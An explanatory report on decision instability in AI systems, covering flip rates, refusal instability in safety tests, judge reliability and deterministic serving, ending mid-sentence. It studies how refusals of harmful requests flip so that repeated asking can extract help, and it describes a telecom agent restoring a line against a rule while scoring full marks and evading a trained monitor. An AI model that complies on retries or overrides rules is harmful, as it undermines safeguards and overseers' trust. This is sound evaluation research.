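# Decision instability in deployed AI systems and the controls proposed for it

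## What a decision flip is and how it is counted

AI systems now make or prepare many small decisions, such as whether a statement is true, which job applicants go on a shortlist, or whether a customer gets a service restored. Decision instability is the tendency of such a system to make an acceptable decision on one occasion and an unacceptable one on another, even though nothing relevant has changed. A test that puts each question to the system only once cannot detect it.

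Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Unstable Intelligence*, a study led from Washington State University. They asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false, ten times with exactly the same prompt, and compared the answers with the articles' findings. Average accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and consistency rose from 80.2% to 86.8%.

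The consistency figure matches the share of hypotheses that got the same answer all ten times, right or wrong. In 2025 ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, for a total of 86.8%. The other 13.2%, about 95 hypotheses, received both answers, down from 19.8%, about 142, in 2024. Average accuracy on the 95 works out at a little over half. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several cases in which the answers split five and five.

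OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones. The two rounds tested different models, so the improvement doesn't show how a single model changes over time. The paper also acknowledges that a published finding may be wrong. That makes the accuracy figures less reliable but doesn't affect the flip count, because when ChatGPT answers both "true" and "false" to the same question, one answer must be wrong.

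### What counts as a flip

A run is one complete execution of a system on one input or task. A decision flip is a change between runs from an acceptable to an unacceptable result, or the reverse, when nothing that should matter has changed.

Most variation between runs is only in wording. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks and measured agreement between runs in both the raw text and the answer extracted from it. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o picked the same option all ten times for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce ten identical texts for any question. On college mathematics, it picked the same option all ten times for only half the questions. A reader can ignore differences in wording, but they may break a program that expects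 a fixed format.

A steady error, by contrast, is the same wrong answer every time. The 13.9% of hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong ten times out of ten are steady errors, and repeating the prompt would only have made a user more confident in them. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from CV screening. Laya, a small open model, gave each CV the same score in all seven runs, but its ability to tell suitable from unsuitable candidates was barely distinguishable from chance (0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing).

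Decision flips differ from drift, which is slow change over months in the system itself. Chen and colleagues, cited in *PromptResponse* (2026), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Making runs close together on one fixed version keeps drift from being counted as flips.

The direction of a flip also matters. When a user objects to an answer without giving a new reason, a model may correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate counts both the same way.

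Refusals can flip, just as labels, scores and verdicts can. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusal and compliance, even at the setting that should remove randomness.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, and its action can flip while its final message looks fine. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, describes a recorded run in which a telecom agent read that a phone line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway. The agent received full marks from the benchmark, which only checked that it had handed the customer over to a human. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists consistency across identical runs as one of four dimensions of reliability, and warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable.

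The status of a whole system or workflow can also flip. Some governance schemes give each system a deployment state, a formal status that sets how people may use it. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) has five: deployable, restricted, due for reassessment, escalated and blocked. A modest change in a threshold or in the measured disagreement between tests can move a system from one state to another, even when the model itself has not changed.

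### How a language model picks its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score $y_i$ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose only "true" and "false" are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "true" 73% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "true" approaches 100%. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero.

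The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The same seed, probabilities and software should produce the same draws, but in practice they may not. OpenAI promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs in its guide to the setting, and Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration match. When Atil and colleagues fixed the seed and set the temperature to zero, accuracy on some tasks still differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. One of their models became fully repeatable when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. They suspect the variation comes from the way commercial servers process many users' requests together. Small rounding differences in the computation can be enough to change which token ranks highest.

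One changed token can change all the text after it, because the model computes each later probability from the text so far. This fits with Atil and colleagues also finding that longer outputs were associated with less agreement in both the extracted answers and the wording.

Many users of recent models cannot adjust these settings. Ul Haq and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface accepts a custom temperature for the GPT-6 models they tested only when reasoning is switched off. According to OpenRouter, which relays requests to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed, judging by a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*

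### How a score becomes a decision

Many systems compute a score and then convert it into a decision. A classifier might score a CV from 0 to 100 and label it "fit" at 50 or above. Here 50 is the decision threshold, the score at which the decision changes. A small change in the score can change the decision only when the score is near the threshold.

Ul Haq and colleagues had four models score 572 CVs seven times each. Repeated scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points with GPT-6 Luna and about 1.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. If a CV averages 54 against a threshold of 50 and its scores follow a bell curve, it would fall below the threshold in about one run in six with Luna and about one in 400 with Sol. A CV that averages 80 would stay above the threshold with either model.

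*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text, on judging whether answers met marking criteria. Over five passes, about 3% of the verdicts on one dataset changed at least once, and every change occurred in a case where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

Counting flips at a threshold can understate a change in probability as well as exaggerate it. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of choices between two patients, telling DeepSeek V4 Flash that one patient was a caregiver produced the experiment's largest average shift in probability. Only 19% of decisions flipped, because many of the probabilities started so far below 0.5 that even a large shift left them under it.

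A candidate's place on a shortlist depends on everyone else's score, so the cut-off moves when other scores change. In the CV study, only 5.6% of Luna's individual labels differed from the usual label for that CV, but an average of 29.6% of the reference top five dropped out in each run. For Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 18.3%. Ties at the cut-off account for part of the gap between the two rates. This instability matters for anyone auditing such a system for discrimination. When the researchers added a name or a demographic label to a CV, between 24.5% and 50% of Luna's shortlisted candidates lost their places, but rerunning unchanged CVs also displaces almost 30%.

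### What a flip rate measures

In this report, the flip rate is the share of test items that receive more than one decision across repeated runs. Researchers also use the name for other quantities, which can give very different figures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two judge models (language models that label the outputs of other systems) to choose between the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The paper defines the flip rate as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, and reports 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other. But the first judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on only eight questions, and the second on only ten, so their flip rates under this report's definition are 72% and 66%.

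These are hard cases, since Yagubyan picked pairs of answers of similar quality. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and one judge tended to favour whichever came first, so some of the flips come from the order rather than from chance in the model. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) uses another definition, the share of items whose decision differs between two versions of a request. This measure can reveal a weakness that identical reruns miss. Laya never flipped on identical CVs, but adding one line with a name or a demographic attribute pushed 11.8% to 23.5% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five.

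The number of flips found also depends on the number of runs. If an item gets the less common of two decisions with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both decisions in $n$ runs is $1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$. At $q = 5\%$, this is about 10% for two runs, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Cicek and colleagues would presumably have found more than 95 unstable hypotheses if they had asked fifty times.

Average scores are a poor substitute for any of these counts, because flips in opposite directions cancel. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of language models on particle-physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten models. Each model's average score varied little (standard deviation of about 0.013), but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs changed between pass and fail.

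### Rare failures over many runs

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. A run succeeds with probability $1-p$, all $n$ succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p = 1\%$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 runs is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it takes almost 30,000, and the chance of seeing the failure in 299 runs is only about 3%. A system that handles 30,000 requests a day would probably produce that failure on its first day.

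Inverting the formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, after $n$ runs without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that such bounds are classical statistics. In small tests the bound is high, so ten identical answers in a row are still compatible with a 26% chance of the other answer on the next try.

All of this assumes that runs are independent, and often they aren't. Huang examined 456 recorded runs of the telecom agent, four on each of 114 tasks, and found no violation of a rule allowing at most one tool call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But runs on the same task resemble each other, and counting each task only once raises the bound to 2.6%.

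Failures also cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the rare errors of mathematics models concentrate on a few values in the problem. If one input in 100 always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 1%, but 299 runs on one of the good inputs will show no failures. Repeated runs can reveal instability on a given input, but finding the bad inputs requires testing a wide range of them. Steps inside a single agent run are a further problem, since a mistake at step 5 can change what the agent sees at step 6.

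### Where controls can act

A control can act before release, before an action takes effect, while the system is in use, or after a failure.

The usual control before deployment is a release gate, a test that a model or update must pass. The arithmetic above limits what this test can show about rare failures. A pass also holds only until the system changes. Huang treats a change of model, prompt, tools or permissions as a new deployment that needs its own evidence, and TechTarget's *Reproducibility* advises companies to retest their prompts whenever a vendor upgrades the model.

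A runtime check is an automatic test of an output or action before it takes effect. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes reviewing outputs from making the check a condition of execution. Huang replayed the telecom recordings with one such check, which rejected all 30 attempts to restore a line after the record showed an ended contract. If every relevant call passes through the check, it no longer matters whether the agent breaks the rule in one run or in all of them. But such a check can only reject calls and cannot make an agent carry out a test it has skipped. A replay also does not show what the agent would have done after the rejection.

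Repeating the question is a cheaper safeguard at the same point, and Cicek and colleagues want it to become standard in regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Voting resolves flips between runs but does not correct errors the system makes consistently.

Monitoring a system in use relies on automatic alarms or on people who review a sample of its decisions. What an alarm catches depends on the examples used to train it. Huang trained a simple monitor on runs labeled by whether the agent had completed its task. It flagged 161 of 231 failed runs and none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

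After a failure, operators can roll back to an earlier version and search the logs for similar cases. Huang's rule checker, using complete logs, found violations in 160 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Logs matter more when a system is unstable, because a rerun may well behave correctly, leaving the original run's log as the only evidence of what went wrong.

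## Refusing a request in one run and complying in the next

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, and safety tests check this training by sending a list of such requests and counting the refusals. Most tests send each request only once, so they miss any request that the model would have granted on a second attempt. *The Instability of Safety*, published by Erik Larsen in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures how often this happens.

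### Larsen's experiment

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. He used the plain requests, without the extra text that attackers add to get around a refusal. He sent them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses.

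A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, labelled every response as "refuse", "partial" or "comply", where "partial" means limited help with warnings. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled only the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The figures below are based on Haiku's labels unless otherwise noted.

For Gemma, 18.4% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs, compared with 26.3% to 27.7% for the other three models.

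A flip rate treats a request that drew one odd response in 20 the same as one that split evenly. Larsen therefore also computes a Safety Stability Index for each request:

$$SSI = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the total. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. The largest count is 11, so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 when every response gets the same label, and its lowest possible value with 20 responses is 0.35.

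Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label. By this standard, 6.7% of requests were unstable for Gemma, 12.0% for Qwen 2.5 and 10.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's flip rate was 27.3%, so most of the requests that flipped still had the same label in at least 16 of their 20 responses.

A model that complies 20 times out of 20 gets an index of 1, just like a model that refuses every time, so a high index doesn't mean that a model is safe. It also doesn't mean that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests in look-alike characters and told the models that the text was encoded. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Larsen's four models, then refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of harmless requests on the same themes. Its index on those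 requests would probably be close to 1.

### Temperature and topic

Flip rates generally rose with temperature. The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
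| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These rates are lower than the overall 18% to 28% partly because they are based on five runs instead of 20. The overall figures also include changes between temperatures, so the table is the better guide for a company that keeps its system at one temperature.

A higher temperature did not make the models comply more often on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0% of responses), although Larsen suspects some of those responses were too incoherent to help anyone.

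In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. As temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the rate barely changed for GPT-4o and two small open models, but it fell from about 8% to 3% for a fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B. That fall may have little to do with refusals, because Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure and 6.1% of the model's responses at temperature zero were gibberish. These results are consistent with Larsen's flip rates, since the average can stay level while more individual requests flip.

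The flips were concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by topic with a keyword search and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. By comparison, 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen attributes this to safety training, which he says gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a protected text is harmful. That seems plausible, but he did not test it.

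The exact percentages by topic are somewhat uncertain. They imply about 132 unstable requests across copyright, hacking and misinformation, but the highest overall share in the paper, 14.3% of 876, is only about 125. Some requests may belong to two topics, or the topic figures may combine the data differently. The gap between copyright and the other topics is large enough to remain under either explanation.

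The overall result is less alarming because most of the instability was in requests for copyrighted text. Reproducing a protected passage is less dangerous than explaining how to break into a computer. Still, the model also refused about one in five hacking requests in some runs and complied in others.

### How many of the flips are real

Larsen counts a change from refusal to partial help as a flip, including at temperature zero. Many people would accept either response, so he recalculated the flip rate with only two labels. The average across the four models fell from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8% when he counted partial answers as compliance, or to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The 11.4% is the share of requests that drew full compliance in some runs and something less in others. The two-label rates fit this report's definition of a decision flip, which requires a change between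 acceptable and unacceptable, better than the headline range does.

The labels themselves are also uncertain. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 responses that both labelled, but most of those responses were refusals, so two judges guessing at the same overall rates would already agree on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Larsen calls 0.62 "substantial", but the judges agreed much less on the responses that matter most, those that at least one of them labeled full compliance. Both judges gave that label to only 1,417 of these 3,453 responses (41%). The Llama judge labeled 940 responses as refusals that Haiku labeled as full compliance.

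Switching judges raised the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as labelling error, because judges disagree about borderline responses, and removing those also removes some real changes in the models' behaviour.

A cleaner check compares the judge's labels for responses that are identical character for character, since any difference must come from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 requests, and the judge, Haiku, gave mixed labels to one of those sets. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero.

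The true number may be much higher. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's responses, that alone would produce about 51 mixed verdicts, well over half of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives one or two out of 45. This extrapolation is rough because identical responses may be easier or harder to label than the others. But it suggests the temperature-zero result is fairly reliable for Llama and doubtful for Qwen 2.5. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models.

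Haiku ran at a temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise, and Larsen suggests using a deterministic judge in future work. That would remove the random disagreement but not the judge's consistent mistakes. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small deterministic judges, one of which agreed with a frontier model on almost four fifths of responses. But every standard judge of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the study undercounted compliance, and on one set of responses these judges found no compliance, while larger judges and human annotators found plenty. Such a judge would also miss flips, because it would give refusals and harmful answers the same kind of label.

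The wording of the judge's instructions may also cause errors. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges' verdicts on agents stayed the same when the rules were reworded without changing their meaning. The judges' combined scores on this and related tests differed by an order of magnitude, which accuracy rankings did not reveal. Larsen used one set of instructions throughout and did not have people label a sample of the responses, so his data cannot show how much the flip rates depend on either choice.

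### How many samples a safety test needs

Larsen's main proposal is to send each request several times, with more samples at higher temperatures. To find out how many samples are enough, he used the 20 responses of Llama 3.1 8B to each request, which the Llama judge had labelled. He drew some of the 20 at random and checked whether their most common label matched that of the full set. The labels matched for 92.5% of requests with one sample, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten.

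For each temperature, he compared smaller numbers of responses with the full set of five. One response matched the full set 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three responses matched it 97.4% of the time at temperature 0.3 and 94.8% at temperature 1. He therefore recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, five at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

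These match rates are somewhat inflated because the pooled verdict includes the samples being compared with it. A more serious problem is that the most common label is the wrong target for many safety tests. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so the pooled verdict is "refuse" and a test that reports a refusal counts as correct. But if each attempt has a 15% chance of full compliance, a user who asks five times has a 56% chance of getting the passage.

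For the 454 combinations of model and request that produced at least one full answer, Larsen estimated that a user would need a median of two attempts to get one. He treats this as evidence that people can exploit unstable refusals. But the median implies that in about half of these combinations, the model complied at least half the time. The figure therefore mostly reflects requests that the models often granted, and is less informative about rare lapses in refusal.

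Estimating how often a model fails takes more samples than finding its usual response. Broadwater sent about 90 prompts to four models at temperature zero, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, more prompts had failed at least once after 100 samples than after three. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is enough for failures that occur in a few percent of runs, but far too few for very rare ones.

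More samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. A request counted as a failure of the model's safeguards if any of its 100 responses passed as a harmful answer. None of the requests had counted as failures in the baseline test, which did not use the 100 repetitions. With them, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 25.

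Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a keyword search cannot distinguish these from harmful answers. A good judge makes fewer such errors, but one that wrongly flags 1% of refusals will probably still flag at least one in a set of 100 refusals. Rare failures found by repeated sampling therefore need to be checked again, preferably by a person, before anyone treats them as real.

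Repeated sampling measures flips but doesn't prevent them. For deployed systems, Larsen recommends low temperatures and, for high-stakes decisions, a vote among several responses. His data support low temperatures only as a way to make behaviour more consistent. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1, but a model that complies with a harmful request at temperature zero will probably do so nearly every time. Larsen did not test voting.

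### Larger and newer models

The four models Larsen tested are much smaller than the ones most people use, and he acknowledges that larger models may behave differently. No public study appears to have repeated his experiment on the frontier models of 2026 with clearly harmful requests. The closest study, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), used harmless and controversial requests.

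In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public collections once each to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then took the prompts each model had refused, left out the clearly harmful ones, and sent the rest back to that model four more times at the provider's default settings. Two judge models labelled each response, and Jordan counted only the responses on which they agreed. Jordan dropped prompts with fewer than three such responses.

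GPT-5.6 Sol refused on some repeats but not others for 1.9% of prompts (9 of 462), compared with 10.1% for Opus 5 (30 of 297) and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (105 of 702). The other three models fell between 9% and 11%. Sol's rate may be low partly because its default settings lack randomness, since it often produced exactly the same text twice in Jordan's main experiment.

These figures are not comparable with Larsen's. Jordan repeated only the prompts that a model had refused the first time, and counted a prompt as consistent if the model then answered it in all four repeats, although changing from refusal to compliance is also a flip. The treatment of disputed labels affects the results even more. Sol's share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on the rule, and under the most permissive rule all six models fall between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises readers to treat the shares as orders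 of magnitude and not to rank the models by them. The data do show that refusals by frontier models still flip on borderline requests.

A smaller study found the same behaviour in a commercial model by repeating a single prompt. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 in February 2026. In the other runs it gave a score, which averaged about 17 in the first round. The researchers regard refusal as the better response here, so the runs that gave a score lent a pseudo-scientific claim some credibility.

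They also found a difference between channels that repeated sampling through only one would miss. Claude Opus 4.1 refused the same prompt in all 15 runs on Anthropic's website but gave a score of 25 every time through the programming interface. The authors could not determine the cause, but a chat website may add its own instructions and filters to the model.

Filters complicate any test of a deployed system. In Jordan's first round, Anthropic's filter blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. Such filters can also be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 choices between a sure option and a gamble. On one task about the model's autonomy, 89% of calls ended in a refusal when the gamble came first, and 1% when the sure option came first. The filter returned no reasons, so the researchers could not find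 out why. Jordan recorded filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Without separate records, a developer who sees a request refused in one run and answered in the next can't tell whether to retrain the model or fix the filter.

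## Small computing differences that lead to different answers

Even with greedy decoding, a model on a live service can give different answers to the same prompt, because rounding in the server's arithmetic depends on how many other people are using the server. This may explain some of the refusals that flipped at temperature zero in Larsen's tests.

### How other users' requests change the arithmetic

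Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of an addition therefore matters. Take the sum of 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

To calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$, a computer first adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$. Near $10^{20}$, neighbouring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are more than 16,000 apart, so the sum is rounded back to $10^{20}$ and the subtraction gives zero. If the calculation is instead grouped as $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$, the two large numbers cancel first and the result is 0.1.

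The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Rounding errors inside a language model are usually much smaller, but the model performs billions of operations for each token, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

Most language models run on GPUs, and on a live service these differences arise mainly because the set of requests a GPU is working on varies. Engineers had often blamed the chips' parallel design, reasoning that if thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order, the additions might also happen in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for text generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

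A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a GPU processes many together far more efficiently than one by one. A large batch gives each core enough work to calculate whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then add the partial results. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. The new grouping changes the rounding, so the same request gets slightly different scores on a quiet server than on a busy one.

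Batch size can also affect the result less directly. The serving software chooses among several kernels, small GPU programs that each carry out one operation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice often depends on the batch, and two kernels that compute the same sum may round it differently. A server may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse saved calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Both can change the order of additions.

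Most of these differences have no visible effect. A rounding difference of 0.02 does not change which token ranks first when the highest-scoring token leads by 5 points. But if "true" scores 20.01 and "false" scores 20.00, the same difference can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks "false", which affects the rest of the text.

### One prompt sent 1,000 times

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

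All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining differences arose at later tokens.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are correct, and the 80 completions are not 80 different decisions. Xin and colleagues give a better indication of how often answers change. They compared a server's answers to the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, varying only the load on the server. The answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%, though some of these changes may have been from one wrong answer to another.

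Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9%. The reasoning models' outputs diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens. These figures include the effect of changing hardware, so they overstate the variation a user of one fixed server would see.

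Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the kernels to add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. For example, when a calculation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, the software always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of blocks to suit the current load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

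The change made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than normal. The company had made little effort to optimise the code. 32-bit numbers also remove most of the differences, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, but take up twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers.

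### Deterministic serving in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang are two popular open-source programs for running language models on one's own servers. Both now have a deterministic mode that builds on the idea of batch invariance, and both leave it off by default.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for its mode, still described it as a beta feature in November 2026. vLLM at first supported only Nvidia's H and B series of data-centre GPUs. It now also supports Nvidia chips back to the A100 generation and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested the mode on a list of models that includes Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models.

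SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the same prompt and seed always give the same response, while different seeds still give different ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the September 2025 post that introduced the mode, reports tests of 50 trials each. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

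An independent check, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), found gaps in both programs. It compared the raw token scores bit by bit while changing the batch, how the prompt was split and the reuse of saved calculations. It also compared the scores a model computes while writing a text one token at a time with those it computes when reading the same text as part of a prompt.

On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode produced matching results in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched every time with one of the two kernel sets the researchers tested. With the other, Triton, the calculations made while writing text matched those made while reading it in only 3 of 384 comparisons. This mismatch could matter in a long chat, where a server may keep its calculations for an earlier reply or discard them and read the reply again. The model's next answer could then depend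 on how much memory the server had free.

On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs produced mismatches in every type of comparison, with either set of kernels. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so operators should check the list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues didn't count how often it did.

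The loss of speed varies widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs with more realistic traffic. Each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal with SGLang's mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's.

Making one customer's results repeatable may also slow the service for other customers. In an experiment reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why operators rarely use deterministic modes outside debugging and verification.

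Newer methods seem to slow serving much less. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one is used. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. *CoRun* (2026) fills incomplete batches up to a fixed size and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant serving. All these figures come from the systems' own developers. If they hold up in everyday use, speed will no longer be a strong reason to leave deterministic serving off. Customers of a commercial service would still depend on the provider to offer it.

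### Committees of models

With deterministic serving, a model gives the same answer whenever the input is exactly the same, but users rarely phrase the same case in exactly the same way. Small changes in wording matter particularly for AI committees, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. Developers hope that the members will correct one another's errors. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tests whether discussion reduces or enlarges small differences.

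The committees had five agents each and discussed 12 policy questions, such as which form of universal health coverage a country should adopt. Most questions had three options, which the researchers designed to be about equally attractive. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote an argument and divided its preference among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agents then voted in private, and another model counted the votes.

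To measure how far apart the runs were, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round. They then calculated the mean distance between all pairs of runs:

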